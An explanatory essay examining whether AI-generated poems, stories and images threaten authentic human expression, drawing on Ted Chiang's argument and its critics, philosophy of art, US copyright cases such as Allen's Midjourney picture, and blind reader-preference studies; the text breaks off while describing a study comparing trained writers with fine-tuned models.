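# Does AI-generated writing and art threaten authentic human expression?

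## What would it mean for AI to threaten authentic expression?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. The two kinds that matter most for writing and art are language models, which write poems, stories and letters, and diffusion models, which make pictures. Both reached a wide public in 2022, and within a few years many people could no longer tell their output from human work. People value a poem or a painting partly because it comes from somebody and expresses what that person thinks or feels, and writers, artists and critics have argued ever since about whether these tools endanger that.

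The argument covers two different practices. Some people ask a model for a finished piece and accept the result. This is a generated work, meaning a text or image whose wording or visual surface a model produced, whoever asked for it. Other people make the piece themselves with some help from a model, such as ideas, edits or a suggested passage. This is an assisted work. Many cases fall in between, and they are hard to place without knowing roughly what the model does and what the user does.

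### From a prompt to a poem or a picture

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word. Developers train it on billions of passages, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the piece that really came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that, after training on enough 19th-century romantic poetry, can produce new poems in a similar style. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a chosen set of works, such as one author's books. When somebody types a prompt, the model gives every piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a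 line cut into segments, each as long as the probability of one candidate word. Even if the most likely word has a probability of 45%, the dart misses its segment more than half the time. Raising a setting called temperature makes the segments more even and the text more surprising, while lowering it makes the text more predictable. Because each draw changes the probabilities for the next, the same prompt rarely produces the same poem twice.

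A language model that writes piece by piece may still do something like planning. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The concept "rabbit" was already active before the second line began, and the line led up to it. The researchers had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. So the choice of rhyme word, which shapes much of what a couplet can say, happened inside the model, and someone who only asked for a poem would have had no part in it.

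A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. Developers add random noise to real images in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and they train the model to predict the noise they added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a separate component turns the prompt into a list of numbers that guides each of several dozen denoising steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, does all this on a compressed version of the image to save computing power. The starting noise is random, so one prompt can produce many different pictures.

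The US Copyright Office has examined how much of an AI-generated work comes from the person, because it decides whether a work has a human author whom the law can protect. For a report in January 2025, it asked an image generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details in the picture that the prompt had not specified: the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and facial expression, the clothes under the robe, and a human hand. IPWatchdog's legal news report *Part Two* (2025) says the Office also noted that the image did not reflect its request for a highly detailed wooden setting.

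Jason Allen tried to register a picture he had made with the image generator Midjourney. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Theatre Dopera Spatial* ruling (2023), he argued that by writing one prompt after another, changing the scene, choosing which parts to emphasise and setting the tone, he had contributed as much as other artists do. The Office refused the registration. Its 2025 report also rejected the idea that revising a prompt until a good picture appears amounts to authorship, and likened it to "re-rolling the dice". Copyright does protect what a person adds by arranging or altering the output, and the report leaves room for a different answer if prompts ever come to control the details.

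The Office's test of control suits copyright law, but it is a less complete guide to expression. A photographer who picks one frame out of two hundred has expressed something by picking it, and so, perhaps, has someone who rejects fifty generated pictures and keeps the next. The cat example still shows how the work is divided by default. The person supplies a subject, a mood and a final yes or no, and the model supplies nearly everything a viewer would notice on a second look.

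### Two senses of "authentic"

In the everyday sense, to express something is to give a thought, feeling or experience a form that other people can perceive. Theories differ over what else expression requires, but most give some role to the maker's state of mind. The writer Ted Chiang's well-known argument against generated art rests on the number of choices a maker has to make. *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019), which predates the current tools, links a work's authenticity to the artist's intention and sincerity, and examines how far anyone can ascribe either to a machine.

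"Authentic" has more than one meaning. In *Authenticity in Art*, the philosopher Denis Dutton (2003) suggests asking, whenever the word comes up, what the thing is supposed to be authentic as opposed to. He gives the example of the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren, who painted pictures that experts accepted as Vermeers. Each is a fake Vermeer but an authentic van Meegeren. A work has what Dutton calls nominal authenticity if it comes from the person, place or period it is attributed to. It has expressive authenticity if it is a true expression of an individual's or a society's values and beliefs. For a single maker, this means the work conveys what the maker thinks, feels or has lived.

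A work can be correctly attributed without expressing what its author believed or felt, or the reverse. In 1949, a year after the Soviet authorities publicly denounced his music, Dmitri Shostakovich wrote *Song of the Forests*, an oratorio praising Stalin's tree-planting programme. Nobody doubts that he composed it, so it is nominally authentic, but many listeners hear it as a bid for safety and doubt that it conveys much of what he believed. Several of Fanny Mendelssohn's songs first appeared in print under her brother Felix's name, but whatever they convey of a composer's feeling is hers. When Queen Victoria sang one of them to Felix, thinking it was his, he had to admit that his sister had written it.

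*Authenticity in aesthetics* (Windsor and García-Carril Puy, 2026) states more exactly what these senses share, arguing that to call something authentic is to assert that it really has some relevant feature it is purported to have. On this account, a poem labeled "written by a language model" is not a fake, because nobody has claimed anything false about it, though it might still be empty. Nominal authenticity fails only when someone misrepresents where a work came from, whereas expressive authenticity can fail even when the label is honest.

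### One birthday poem, made three ways

Suppose a woman writes a poem for her brother's fortieth birthday. It takes her two evenings. Some of the lines are a syllable too long, but one couplet goes:

> You sank Dad's boat and said it was the tide.
> It was a lake. I backed you up. I lied.

The poem is hers in both senses, because she wrote it and because it contains a memory, a joke and a small confession that nobody else could have put there.

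In the second version she pastes the poem into a chatbot and asks for a polish. Every line now scans, and the couplet reads:

> You sank Dad's boat and blamed it on the tide;
> I knew the truth, but I was on your side.

This is an assisted work that keeps the boat, the loyalty and the affection. It loses the joke, which depended on the lake, and her admission that she lied to their father. A model that only corrected her spelling would have removed nothing. How much the loss matters depends on what she does next. If she notices the missing lake and puts it back, she has used the model much as she might use a friend who is good at metre. If she likes the smoother version and sends it as it stands, the poem now means something slightly different from what she meant, and she may not know it. Human editors flatten jokes too, but they aren't instantly available to everyone who writes. If a few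 models smooth millions of drafts in the same direction, the likely result is homogenisation, in which different people's works become more alike.

In the third version, she doesn't write the poem herself. She types a one-line request for a funny poem for her brother's fortieth birthday and gets twenty neat lines about candles, creaking knees and grey hair. The poem doesn't mention the boat because her request didn't. She chose to mark the birthday with a funny poem and to send this one, but the poem's content would suit any brother turning forty.

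A generated poem can still express something. People have sent each other printed verses in greeting cards for well over a century without much worry about authenticity. The sender expresses something by choosing and sending the card, and both people know that a stranger wrote the verse. The generated poem differs mainly in that her brother may not know that she didn't write it. She could also have typed a longer request that included the boat, the lake and the lie. The model would then be putting her own memory into words, and for someone with vivid memories and no ear for verse, the result might express more of her than anything she could write alone. This is the best case for generated work in private life, and it depends on her putting a lot into the request.

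The brother may well enjoy the third version most, because it is the most fluent. But the handwritten poem also lets him infer that she remembers the lake and that she spent some time on him. From the one-line version, he can infer only that she remembered the date, and if he takes it for her own work, he will believe something false about those two evenings.

### Four things that could be at risk

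The three poems illustrate separate worries that public debate tends to treat as one. These concern the meaning of the works, the abilities and voices of the people who make them, the audience's trust in who is speaking, and the room left for human work in the market and the culture. The evidence for each differs in kind and strength, and confirming one worry would not automatically confirm another. For example, a meaningless generated poem could do no harm, and a moving, honestly labelled one could still put a poet out of work.

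Whether a generated work means anything is mostly a question for argument. Facts about how models work constrain the answer. The rhyme experiment, for example, shows that some structure precedes the words. Tests on readers are of limited help. They can show that people find meaning in a generated poem, but people also find faces in clouds, and the dispute is over whether anyone or anything put the meaning there.

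The effect on makers is easier to measure, and psychologists have begun to do so. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg asked 201 American adults to think of one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and to rate how authentic they had felt while making each. On a seven-point scale, the solo work averaged 6.14 and the assisted work 4.95. A second study with 250 British adults found almost the same gap, 6.21 against 4.97. The British participants also rated their assisted work about half a point lower in quality, but the gap in how much of their love they thought each work contained was more than three times as large.

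These differences are substantial and fit the intuition about the polished couplet. But the participants chose which works to recall, and people may well use a model for the pieces they care less about, which would produce a gap even if the model itself did not make the work feel less authentic. A score near 5 is also on the positive side of the scale, so the typical participant felt less authentic with AI but did not feel like a fraud. Feeling authentic is only part of what is at stake for makers, and ratings of past works cannot show whether people who lean on models lose the ability to write without them.

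AI-generated writing may weaken the brother's trust in what his sister writes. Researchers can test for this effect by showing people the same work with and without information about its origin. Carson and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that people are generally poor at telling generated work from human work and that they like a work less once they suspect or learn that a machine made it. If both findings hold outside the laboratory, the damage could extend to human work. If the brother knows how easy the third version is to produce, he has some reason to doubt the first, and his sister has no simple way to prove that she spent two evenings on it.

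Sales, commissions and jobs are evidence of how much room AI leaves for human work. People who write greeting-card verse for a living can lose their market to AI, while amateurs who write birthday poems have none to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to the end of 2025, found no effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations, such as writing. Such figures are more concrete than arguments about meaning, but demand for writers can fall for several reasons at once, and the figures count only paid work, which leaves out most of the poems, letters and drawings that people make.

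## Can a work that a model generated express anything?

The best-known case that a generated work cannot express anything is the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's *New Yorker* essay *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* (2024). Chiang makes two separate arguments, one about how much of a generated work the user decides and the other about whether anybody is speaking when a model produces a sentence.

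### The argument from choices

The argument about the user has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Art results from making a great many choices, small ones as well as large ones.
2. A person who gives a model a short prompt makes few choices.
3. The model fills in the rest with something other than the user's choices, either an average of what other writers have done or an imitation of one writer in particular.
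4. So the user has not made art, and the result tends to be bland or derivative.

Chiang illustrates this with rough numbers, which he admits oversimplify. A writer chooses almost every word, so a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred. If a model turns that prompt into a ten-thousand-word story, the user has made about 1% of the choices and the model has to supply the equivalent of the rest.

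To argue that small choices matter, he imagines replacing every sentence in a good thriller with one that means the same, and he doubts that the book would still be as entertaining. The chatbot made this kind of replacement on a small scale when it polished the birthday couplet and removed the joke.

Counting words is also a poor measure because it gives every choice equal weight, when some choices determine far more of the result than others. In the case of the birthday poem, the sister's request ran to about ten words and the poem to perhaps 150, so by Chiang's arithmetic she made around 7% of the choices, a much larger share than his story-writer. Yet there was almost nothing of her in the poem. Another dozen words mentioning the boat, the lake and the lie would have changed it completely.

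Photography is an obvious test, because a camera also fills in nearly all the detail in a picture. Someone who photographs a tree doesn't decide on each leaf. Chiang suspects that early viewers didn't see what choices photographers made, and that people gradually discovered how many there were. He thinks text-to-image generators don't allow for that many choices, because a painter makes far more decisions than would fit into a prompt of a few hundred words.

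That claim depends on how much text a user can enter, and Chiang more or less accepts this. He imagines a generator that takes tens of thousands of words over many sessions, and grants that its user could deserve to be called an artist. He describes the film director Bennett Miller as coming close to this. Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, to arrive at twenty for a gallery exhibition.

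How well persistence like Miller's answers the argument depends mostly on what the user changes between attempts. Jason Allen, who made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, told the U.S. Copyright Office that he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four pictures each time, so he had about 2,500 to choose from. Picking one of 2,500 pictures is equivalent to picking one word from a vocabulary of 2,500, so it counts as about one choice in Chiang's terms. By the same measure, Miller's selection of twenty pictures from 100,000 equals roughly two dozen words. Rewording the prompt between attempts can add much more. The choices accumulate if the user learns from each rejected picture what to ask for next, but someone who only reruns the prompt and hopes for a better result adds very few.

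So the premise that prompts contain few choices is true of a common way of using the tools, but careful users can make many more choices. Chiang's fallback argument is that companies will keep selling products that produce a lot from little input, and he notes that Miller could not get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E. For images, this prediction has held up only in part. Models that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English arrived in early 2025, though most users presumably still want a picture quickly.

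Chiang's argument is stronger for prose. In an interview after a lecture at Princeton, which the Center for Digital Humanities published as *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he pointed out that writers have very little overhead for a new technology to remove. A film-maker's budget limits what is possible, but a novelist can do much the same work with a pencil as with a word processor. He said a writer's medium is sentences, and he could not picture a technology that gives writers more control over them. He allowed one exception, writing that uses language models to say something about language models, and compared its prospects to those of scanography, a niche art form that exploits the effects of digital scanners.

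This restatement is better than the original because it replaces a count with a question about control. Someone who wants a particular sentence has to specify it, and the only way to specify it fully is to write it. But the restatement leaves out other kinds of help. If a model points out that the second chapter is dull, the writer gains no extra control over sentences, but the book may still end up better.

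### Three replies

In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), the journalist Matteo Wong attacks the premise that art comes from many choices by listing artists who deliberately gave up control. A well-known Dada collage came from dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they landed. Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. Tristan Tzara, Samuel Beckett and John Cage used chance in their texts. Wong adds that the French art establishment once mocked Manet and Monet because their canvases seemed to require less effort than academic painting, and asks what ratio of decisions to canvas size would qualify something as art.

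Nobody knows whether a work that a model generated can express anything. Wong's examples refute the idea that the number of choices makes something art, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that a person's choices have to matter. Whoever made the collage by dropping paper decided that chance should place it and that the result was worth keeping, and those two decisions are the point of the collage. Wong partly concedes this when he writes that people devoted time and attention to conceiving the work in all his cases. He also declines to claim that a romance novel straight from a model would be art. He reads Chiang as measuring art by hours of toil, although Chiang explicitly denies that art has to involve tedium.

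In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* (2024), the critic Henry Oliver disputes the premise that prompts contain few choices. He points out that users can prompt repeatedly, and that a model makes very different choices depending on what they ask. He also disputes Chiang's related claim that any writing worth a reader's attention results from its author's effort, since some good pages are written without conscious effort.

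The point about prompting again answers the hundred-word example, though how far depends on what the user does between attempts. The point about effort succeeds only against a narrow reading that counts just the effort spent on the page itself. Oliver himself says that good writers need a lot of practice, so a page that comes easily may draw on effort the writer made years before. Someone who has never written much has no such practice to draw on when a model produces a page just as easily. Oliver also suggests, more broadly, that generative AI is a new medium that may produce its own art form, as celluloid produced Hollywood. That is speculation about the future, and in 2024 Oliver agreed with Chiang that the poetry so far was poor.

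Henry Farrell, a political scientist who writes the newsletter Programmable Mutter, mostly didn't dispute the premises but questioned how much depends on the conclusion. In *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, he argues that people can accept generated art as art and still worry that the tools will make culture blander. Whether that worry is justified depends on evidence about variety, not on a definition of art. This doesn't refute Chiang, but it shows that his opponents could be right that AI can make art and still be wrong about its effect on culture.

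Farrell also gives an example that bears on expression more directly than he intends. In a novel by Gene Wolfe, a prisoner comes from a country whose people may speak only in officially approved sentences. He enters a storytelling competition and tells a story by stringing together twenty-seven of these sentences, none of which he wrote. The narrator can't tell whether the story praises the regime or condemns it. If a person can say that much by arranging sentences that other people wrote, then a user who selects and arranges generated passages can also express something. However, a user who accepts a finished story hasn't chosen the sentences or their order, as the prisoner did.

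The premise that the model fills the gap with an average combines two claims. The first, that the model's choices are not the user's, is plainly true. The second, that those choices are dull, is a claim about quality, which Chiang made when he thought language models wrote terrible fiction. Models have improved a great deal since then, and blind tests are needed to settle whether readers still find the results bland. If the results turn out to be good, the second claim is wrong, but the user still did not write the sentences.

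### "I am happy to see you"

Chiang's second argument is that a model does not use language at all, because language requires an intention to communicate. It is easy, he writes, to get ChatGPT to produce the words "I am happy to see you", but ChatGPT is not happy to see anyone and has no wish to communicate such a feeling. Dogs and very young children, by contrast, can show that they are pleased when someone arrives, even though they have no words. He compares the model's sentences to the large dark spots on some butterflies' wings, which fool birds into seeing a predator's eyes.

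Expression does not depend on originality. People have said "I'm sorry" countless times, and it still means something when the speaker is sincere. This is a difficulty for the argument from choices, because a two-word apology involves only about two. If it can fully express remorse, expression cannot consist in making many choices. Counting choices may help to show how much of a long work belongs to the user, but it does not explain how a person expresses anything.

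Chiang is more certain that ChatGPT feels nothing than anyone's understanding of these systems justifies, but his argument doesn't need that certainty. A model trained on huge numbers of greetings will write "I am happy to see you" wherever a greeting fits, whether or not it has any inner states, so the sentence gives readers no evidence that the model is reporting happiness.

The argument also leaves out the user. Suppose the sister asks a chatbot for a line of welcome, gets "I am happy to see you", and sends it because she is happy to see her brother. She means the sentence, just as someone who sends a greeting card means its verse. A user can adopt words this way when they are few enough to check against what she feels. This is harder with a long poem or a novel, because she would have to find that she meant hundreds of sentences, including details that had never occurred to her.

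Expression theories of art, which define art by the feeling it conveys, support this argument. Leo Tolstoy gave the classic version in *What Is Art?*, finished in the late 1890s. He defined art as an activity in which one person consciously uses external signs to pass on feelings he has lived through, so that others feel them too. His example is a boy who meets a wolf, is frightened, and later tells the story so well that his listeners are frightened too. The boy may even invent the wolf, provided he has known the fear and wants to share it.

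On this account, a ghost story that a model wrote by itself is not art, however frightening, because no one's fear has passed to the reader. But listeners can't tell from their own reaction whether a person's feeling has reached them. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) cites experiments in which generated music scored about as well as human compositions on emotional communication. Tolstoy knew that art could be counterfeited and thought that sincerity, the artist's own need to express the feeling, was the most important condition. Still, his theory is more favorable to some users than Chiang's essay is. A woman who remembers the lake, feels guilty about the lie, and asks a model to put this into verse is trying to pass on something she has lived through, and for Tolstoy it matters whether the verse conveys it.

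The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood set a stricter condition. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), he argues that people who express an emotion start with only a vague sense of being stirred up, and find out what they feel by working it into words, paint or sound. In craft, by contrast, he says the maker knows the desired result beforehand and chooses the means to reach it. He also separates expressing an emotion from describing it. Calling a feeling "sadness" groups it with other people's sadness, whereas expressing it shows how this sadness differs from others.

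A typical prompt, such as "a sad poem about my father", names a general kind of feeling and orders a product to match, so it does not count as expression under either of Collingwood's distinctions. If the poem contains a particular sadness, the user did not discover it by writing. But a slower use of the same tool could fit his theory. A person who reads a draft, thinks "no, it wasn't grief, it was relief", and changes direction has learned something about the feeling by working on the poem. Collingwood would probably still have asked whether choosing among somebody else's sentences teaches a person as much as struggling to write her own.

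### Meaning without an author

Other critics have denied that a work's meaning depends on what its author felt or intended. W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. The words of a poem have public meanings that the author cannot change by having meant something else. They advise readers to attribute the thoughts in a lyric poem to a dramatic speaker, a character in the poem, rather than to the poet. In 1970 Beardsley went further and argued that a text can have a meaning even if no author had any part in forming it, and one of his examples was verse generated by a computer.

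If this is right, a generated poem can be about loss, contain irony and reward close reading. But this answers only part of Chiang's argument, for two reasons. Wimsatt and Beardsley assumed that somebody had made the poem, and they quoted with approval the remark that its words "come out of a head, not out of a hat". They also distinguished poems from practical messages, which succeed only if the hearer correctly infers what the speaker intended. "I am happy to see you" is normally a practical message. A character in a generated poem can be happy to see someone, but a chatbot that greets a user with those words appears to be reporting a feeling.

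In "The Death of the Author" (1967), Roland Barthes described a text as a tissue of quotations from many parts of culture, which the writer can only mix, and argued that its unity lies in the reader. This describes a language model's output surprisingly well. His argument doesn't show that generated texts express anything, but it implies that readers were wrong to look for the author's self in human texts too. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to fear that AI threatens authentic expression in literature, because on Barthes's view literature never expressed the author's self. Far fewer people would accept the same claim about an apology or a love letter.

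The literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels took the opposite side in "Against Theory" (1982). They imagine waves that wash a stanza of Wordsworth onto a beach. A walker who found it, they argue, would have to suppose either that some agent wrote it or that the marks only happen to resemble words. Chiang takes essentially the same view of ChatGPT. A language model is a hard case for this view, though, because its sentences make sense as a result of learning from billions of passages that people wrote in order to say things, not by coincidence.

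Philosophers of music distinguish between being expressive of an emotion and expressing it. Peter Kivy observed that a St Bernard's face is expressive of sadness even when the dog is content. A generated poem can be expressive of grief in the same way, and that gives readers much of what they want from poems. But the poem expresses grief only if somebody's grief is behind it, and the only one involved who can indisputably feel grief is the person who asked for the poem, kept it or changed it.

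### Reasons and control

The question then becomes how much a user has to do before a generated work counts as hers. Cao argues that authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops, and rejects the usual measures, including the amount of manual work, the origin of the idea and the right to make the final selection. A user can type many prompts and still choose only among possibilities set by the system's defaults, while another can leave nearly all the execution to the model and still decide the theme, the structure and the standard for what is good enough.

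The idea comes from "meaningful human control", a standard that ethicists proposed for automated systems. It requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and it requires that some identifiable person understands the system and can answer for what it does. Cao argues that art needs an adjustment because artists often don't have their reasons at the outset. They find them along the way, much as Collingwood thought. The adjusted version has four conditions:

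- The creator's reasons can form and change during the work.
- The creator reflects on these changes and accepts or rejects them, though not necessarily in words.
- The changed reasons alter what happens next, and are not just a story told afterwards.
- The creator can refuse what the system offers and take the work in a direction it did not suggest.

Someone must also still be answerable for the key choices. Cao's example of failure is a user who asks for a cat in boots, gets one, then tries again, adjusts the settings and picks a favourite from many candidates. All of this can happen within the system's default style, which may shape the user's taste more than the user shapes the picture. Cao suggests that creators ask themselves, among other questions, which output they would reject even if it were visually impressive, and why.

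This is a better test than Chiang's count. It explains why the Dada collage has an author despite its few decisions, and why hundreds of prompts may or may not add up to authorship. It also explains what went wrong with the polished birthday couplet, where the sister dropped the lake without noticing that she had a reason to keep it. Its weakness is that others can't apply it by looking at the work. Only the creator knows whether a reason changed the picture or came afterward, and people are good at finding reasons for what they already like.

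Another problem is that a patron can meet all four conditions without being the author. Someone who commissions a portrait may reject three sketches, explain why, discover in the process what she wants, and send the painter in a new direction, but the author is obviously the painter. Cao accepts that the conditions are not sufficient for authorship but does not say what else is required. With an image generator, it is unclear whether anyone has the painter's role.

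### Could the model be the artist?

Most philosophers say that a work generated by a model has no author, or that its author is the user. Klenk (2025) surveys the positions in *The Ethics of Generative AI*. Some hold that models cannot be authors because they lack intention and understanding. Others describe the output as an authorless work. Still others propose that the user and the system are co-authors, as on an academic paper. Klenk notes a tension in the co-authorship proposal, since people normally reserve that role for one another.

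A minority would credit the machine as the author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his system, the "Creativity Machine", as the sole author of the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and tried to register it for copyright. In *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, Elmahjub (2025) reports that the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman argue that the law should recognise AI authorship, with people or companies holding the rights, because the alternative is to pretend that a person made the work. Another scholar supports full legal personhood for autonomous systems. Elmahjub replies that an author that cannot bargain, license or testify is a useless fiction.

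The demand for honesty about origins strongly supports the minority's view, but a label reading "no human author" would satisfy it equally well. To show that a model is an artist in the sense at issue here, its defenders would need to show that it has something to express. Anthropic's rhyme experiment is about the closest evidence, since working towards a rhyme word looks like a small aim, but aiming at a rhyme is different from wanting to tell somebody something. Cao adds that any direction in a model's output derives from its training data, design and human feedback. This doesn't settle the question either, because people also get their aims from upbringing and culture. Nobody has yet found an aim in a model that would make a poem the model's own testimony, but nobody has shown that future systems could not have one.

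### Prompts and control in copyright law

US copyright law has had to settle a version of this dispute, and the part that concerns machines is nearly settled. In March 2025 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal to register Thaler's picture. It reasoned that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human, because the Act bases the length of protection on the author's life plus seventy years and gives certain rights to an author's widow, widower or children. On March 2, 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). This leaves the lower ruling in place but does not endorse it. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), notes that the justices can still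 consider the human-authorship requirement in a later case.

How much a person must contribute is still unsettled, and the main test is Allen's picture, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. After writing at least 624 prompts, Allen used Photoshop to remove flaws and paint in new areas, then enlarged the image with another program. The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to consider his own edits if he excluded the part that Midjourney had generated. He insisted on registering the whole picture, and the Office refused.

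Allen sued in September 2024. The government answered him most fully in a January brief, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It relies on an old rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. According to the brief, Allen's prompts conveyed ideas about subject, tone, colour and period, and Midjourney turned them into a picture. This puts him in the position of a collector who gives an artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, so the government's whole case is in effect the patron problem in Cao's theory.

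The government's lawyers support this with examples of how loosely Midjourney followed instructions. When someone asked for a happy white bunny with low ears in front of a rainbow, several of the four pictures showed bunnies with high ears, and one showed a bunny with an ear missing. One request for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers. Midjourney's guide warned that a user who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a picture with a cake in it.

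In August 2025, Allen compared his use of AI to the use of a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* case page. He has a good precedent in an 1884 Supreme Court ruling that a photograph by Napoleon Sarony could have an author, although a machine had recorded it, because Sarony had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts this precedent but argues that nothing in Allen's description of his prompts matches Sarony's choices. Allen replies that luck has always played a part in photography. The government answers that randomness does not by itself rule out copyright, but that when one prompt yields pictures with different compositions, lighting and colours, the prompt cannot have determined those features.

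That criticism is fair for a single prompt but less convincing for 624 of them. The government's lawyers say there is no sign that Allen's earlier prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last one. This may be true of the software, but Allen presumably learned from every attempt, and on Cao's account the prompts have to influence the work by way of the creator's reasons. Allen made this hard to establish by refusing to disclose his prompts, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick, so nobody else can compare what he asked for with what he got.

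A work can also be expressive without qualifying for copyright. To support its position, the Copyright Office cites the case of Chapman Kelley, an artist who planted a large wildflower display in a Chicago park. An appeals court denied the display copyright because it owed its form to the forces of nature, but few people would infer that Kelley expressed nothing by planting it. Courts need a rule about who may stop others from copying, and they can reasonably refuse that power to someone who has made something expressive.

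Copyright rules differ in other countries. British law, as Elmahjub explains, treats the person who makes the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, though the government has questioned whether this rule suits modern systems. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion, because the user's prompts and settings reflected his own aesthetic choices.

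In the United States, Allen's case was still pending in late May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that a second challenge, over a picture called *Suryast*, reached a federal court in California on May 8. Its maker, Ankit Sahni, gave an AI tool his own photograph of a sunset and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style to apply, so he contributed more than words. Neither case involves the tools that many people now use. The U.S. Copyright Office states in a footnote that Allen's suit does not concern the 2025 models that can edit an image step by step. It says that with the Midjourney of 2022, Allen could only accept each whole picture or reject it and try again.

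## Do people prefer human work when they cannot see who made it?

Ted Chiang expected the choices a model makes for a user to be bland. Researchers usually test this with blind evaluation, in which people judge a work without knowing who or what made it. Since 2024 they have run such tests on poems, short stories and passages of literary fiction. General readers have mostly failed to tell generated writing from human writing, and have often preferred the generated writing. Trained writers preferred human work by a wide margin until researchers fine-tuned a model on the books of the author it was imitating.

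### ChatGPT against ten poets

In November 2024 Brian Porter, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, and the philosopher Edouard Machery published two experiments on poetry. They chose five fairly short poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five it produced for each.

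Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that in the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five AI imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right about 46% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from random guessing. Over more than 16,000 guesses, that gap is unlikely to be luck, so readers were probably relying on misleading clues. One seems to have been difficulty, which they took as a sign of AI writing. The poem they most often mistook for a machine's was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", and one participant complained that it made no sense and could not have come from someone with feelings.

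In the second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including rhythm, beauty and originality. The researchers told a third of them that a chatbot had written the poems, told another third that a person had, and told the rest nothing. Those told nothing rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average than the human-written ones. Porter and Machery suggested that the generated poems were easier to understand, so they conveyed a mood or theme more clearly to people who rarely read poetry.

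Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reports finding almost no original thought or phrase in the fifty generated poems in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). One of the Chaucer imitations was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and one of the Dickinson imitations began with a real stanza of hers. He also found that a crude rule sorted about 88% of the poems correctly. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. Davis devised it after seeing the poems, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in a standard anthology as human-written.

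So the poems were quite easy to tell apart, but the participants didn't know what to look for. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less, although the more experienced ones did no better. Davis also thinks the choice of poets mattered, since Eliot and Plath were not writing for a mass audience and Kipling or Dorothy Parker might have done better. People preferred easier poems long before computers could write them. Davis recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen unsigned poems. Some of them praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, while the students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne.

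### Trained writers against models

Porter and Machery's readers were mostly inexperienced, and the AI model they used was already old. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) set up a more demanding contest in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They paid 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, $75 for each passage of up to 450 words. The passages imitated 50 well-known authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. For each author, the writers received twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a summary of what happens in a real passage by that author. They had as much time as they wanted to write the passage as the author might have.

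The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works. They bought the e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each passage, and trained each copy to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They excluded the passages used in the contest from the training.

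The same 28 writers then judged passages, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain. Each judge saw a human passage and a generated one side by side, without labels, and picked the better written one. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and picked the passage closer to it. The study collected 10,920 of these choices.

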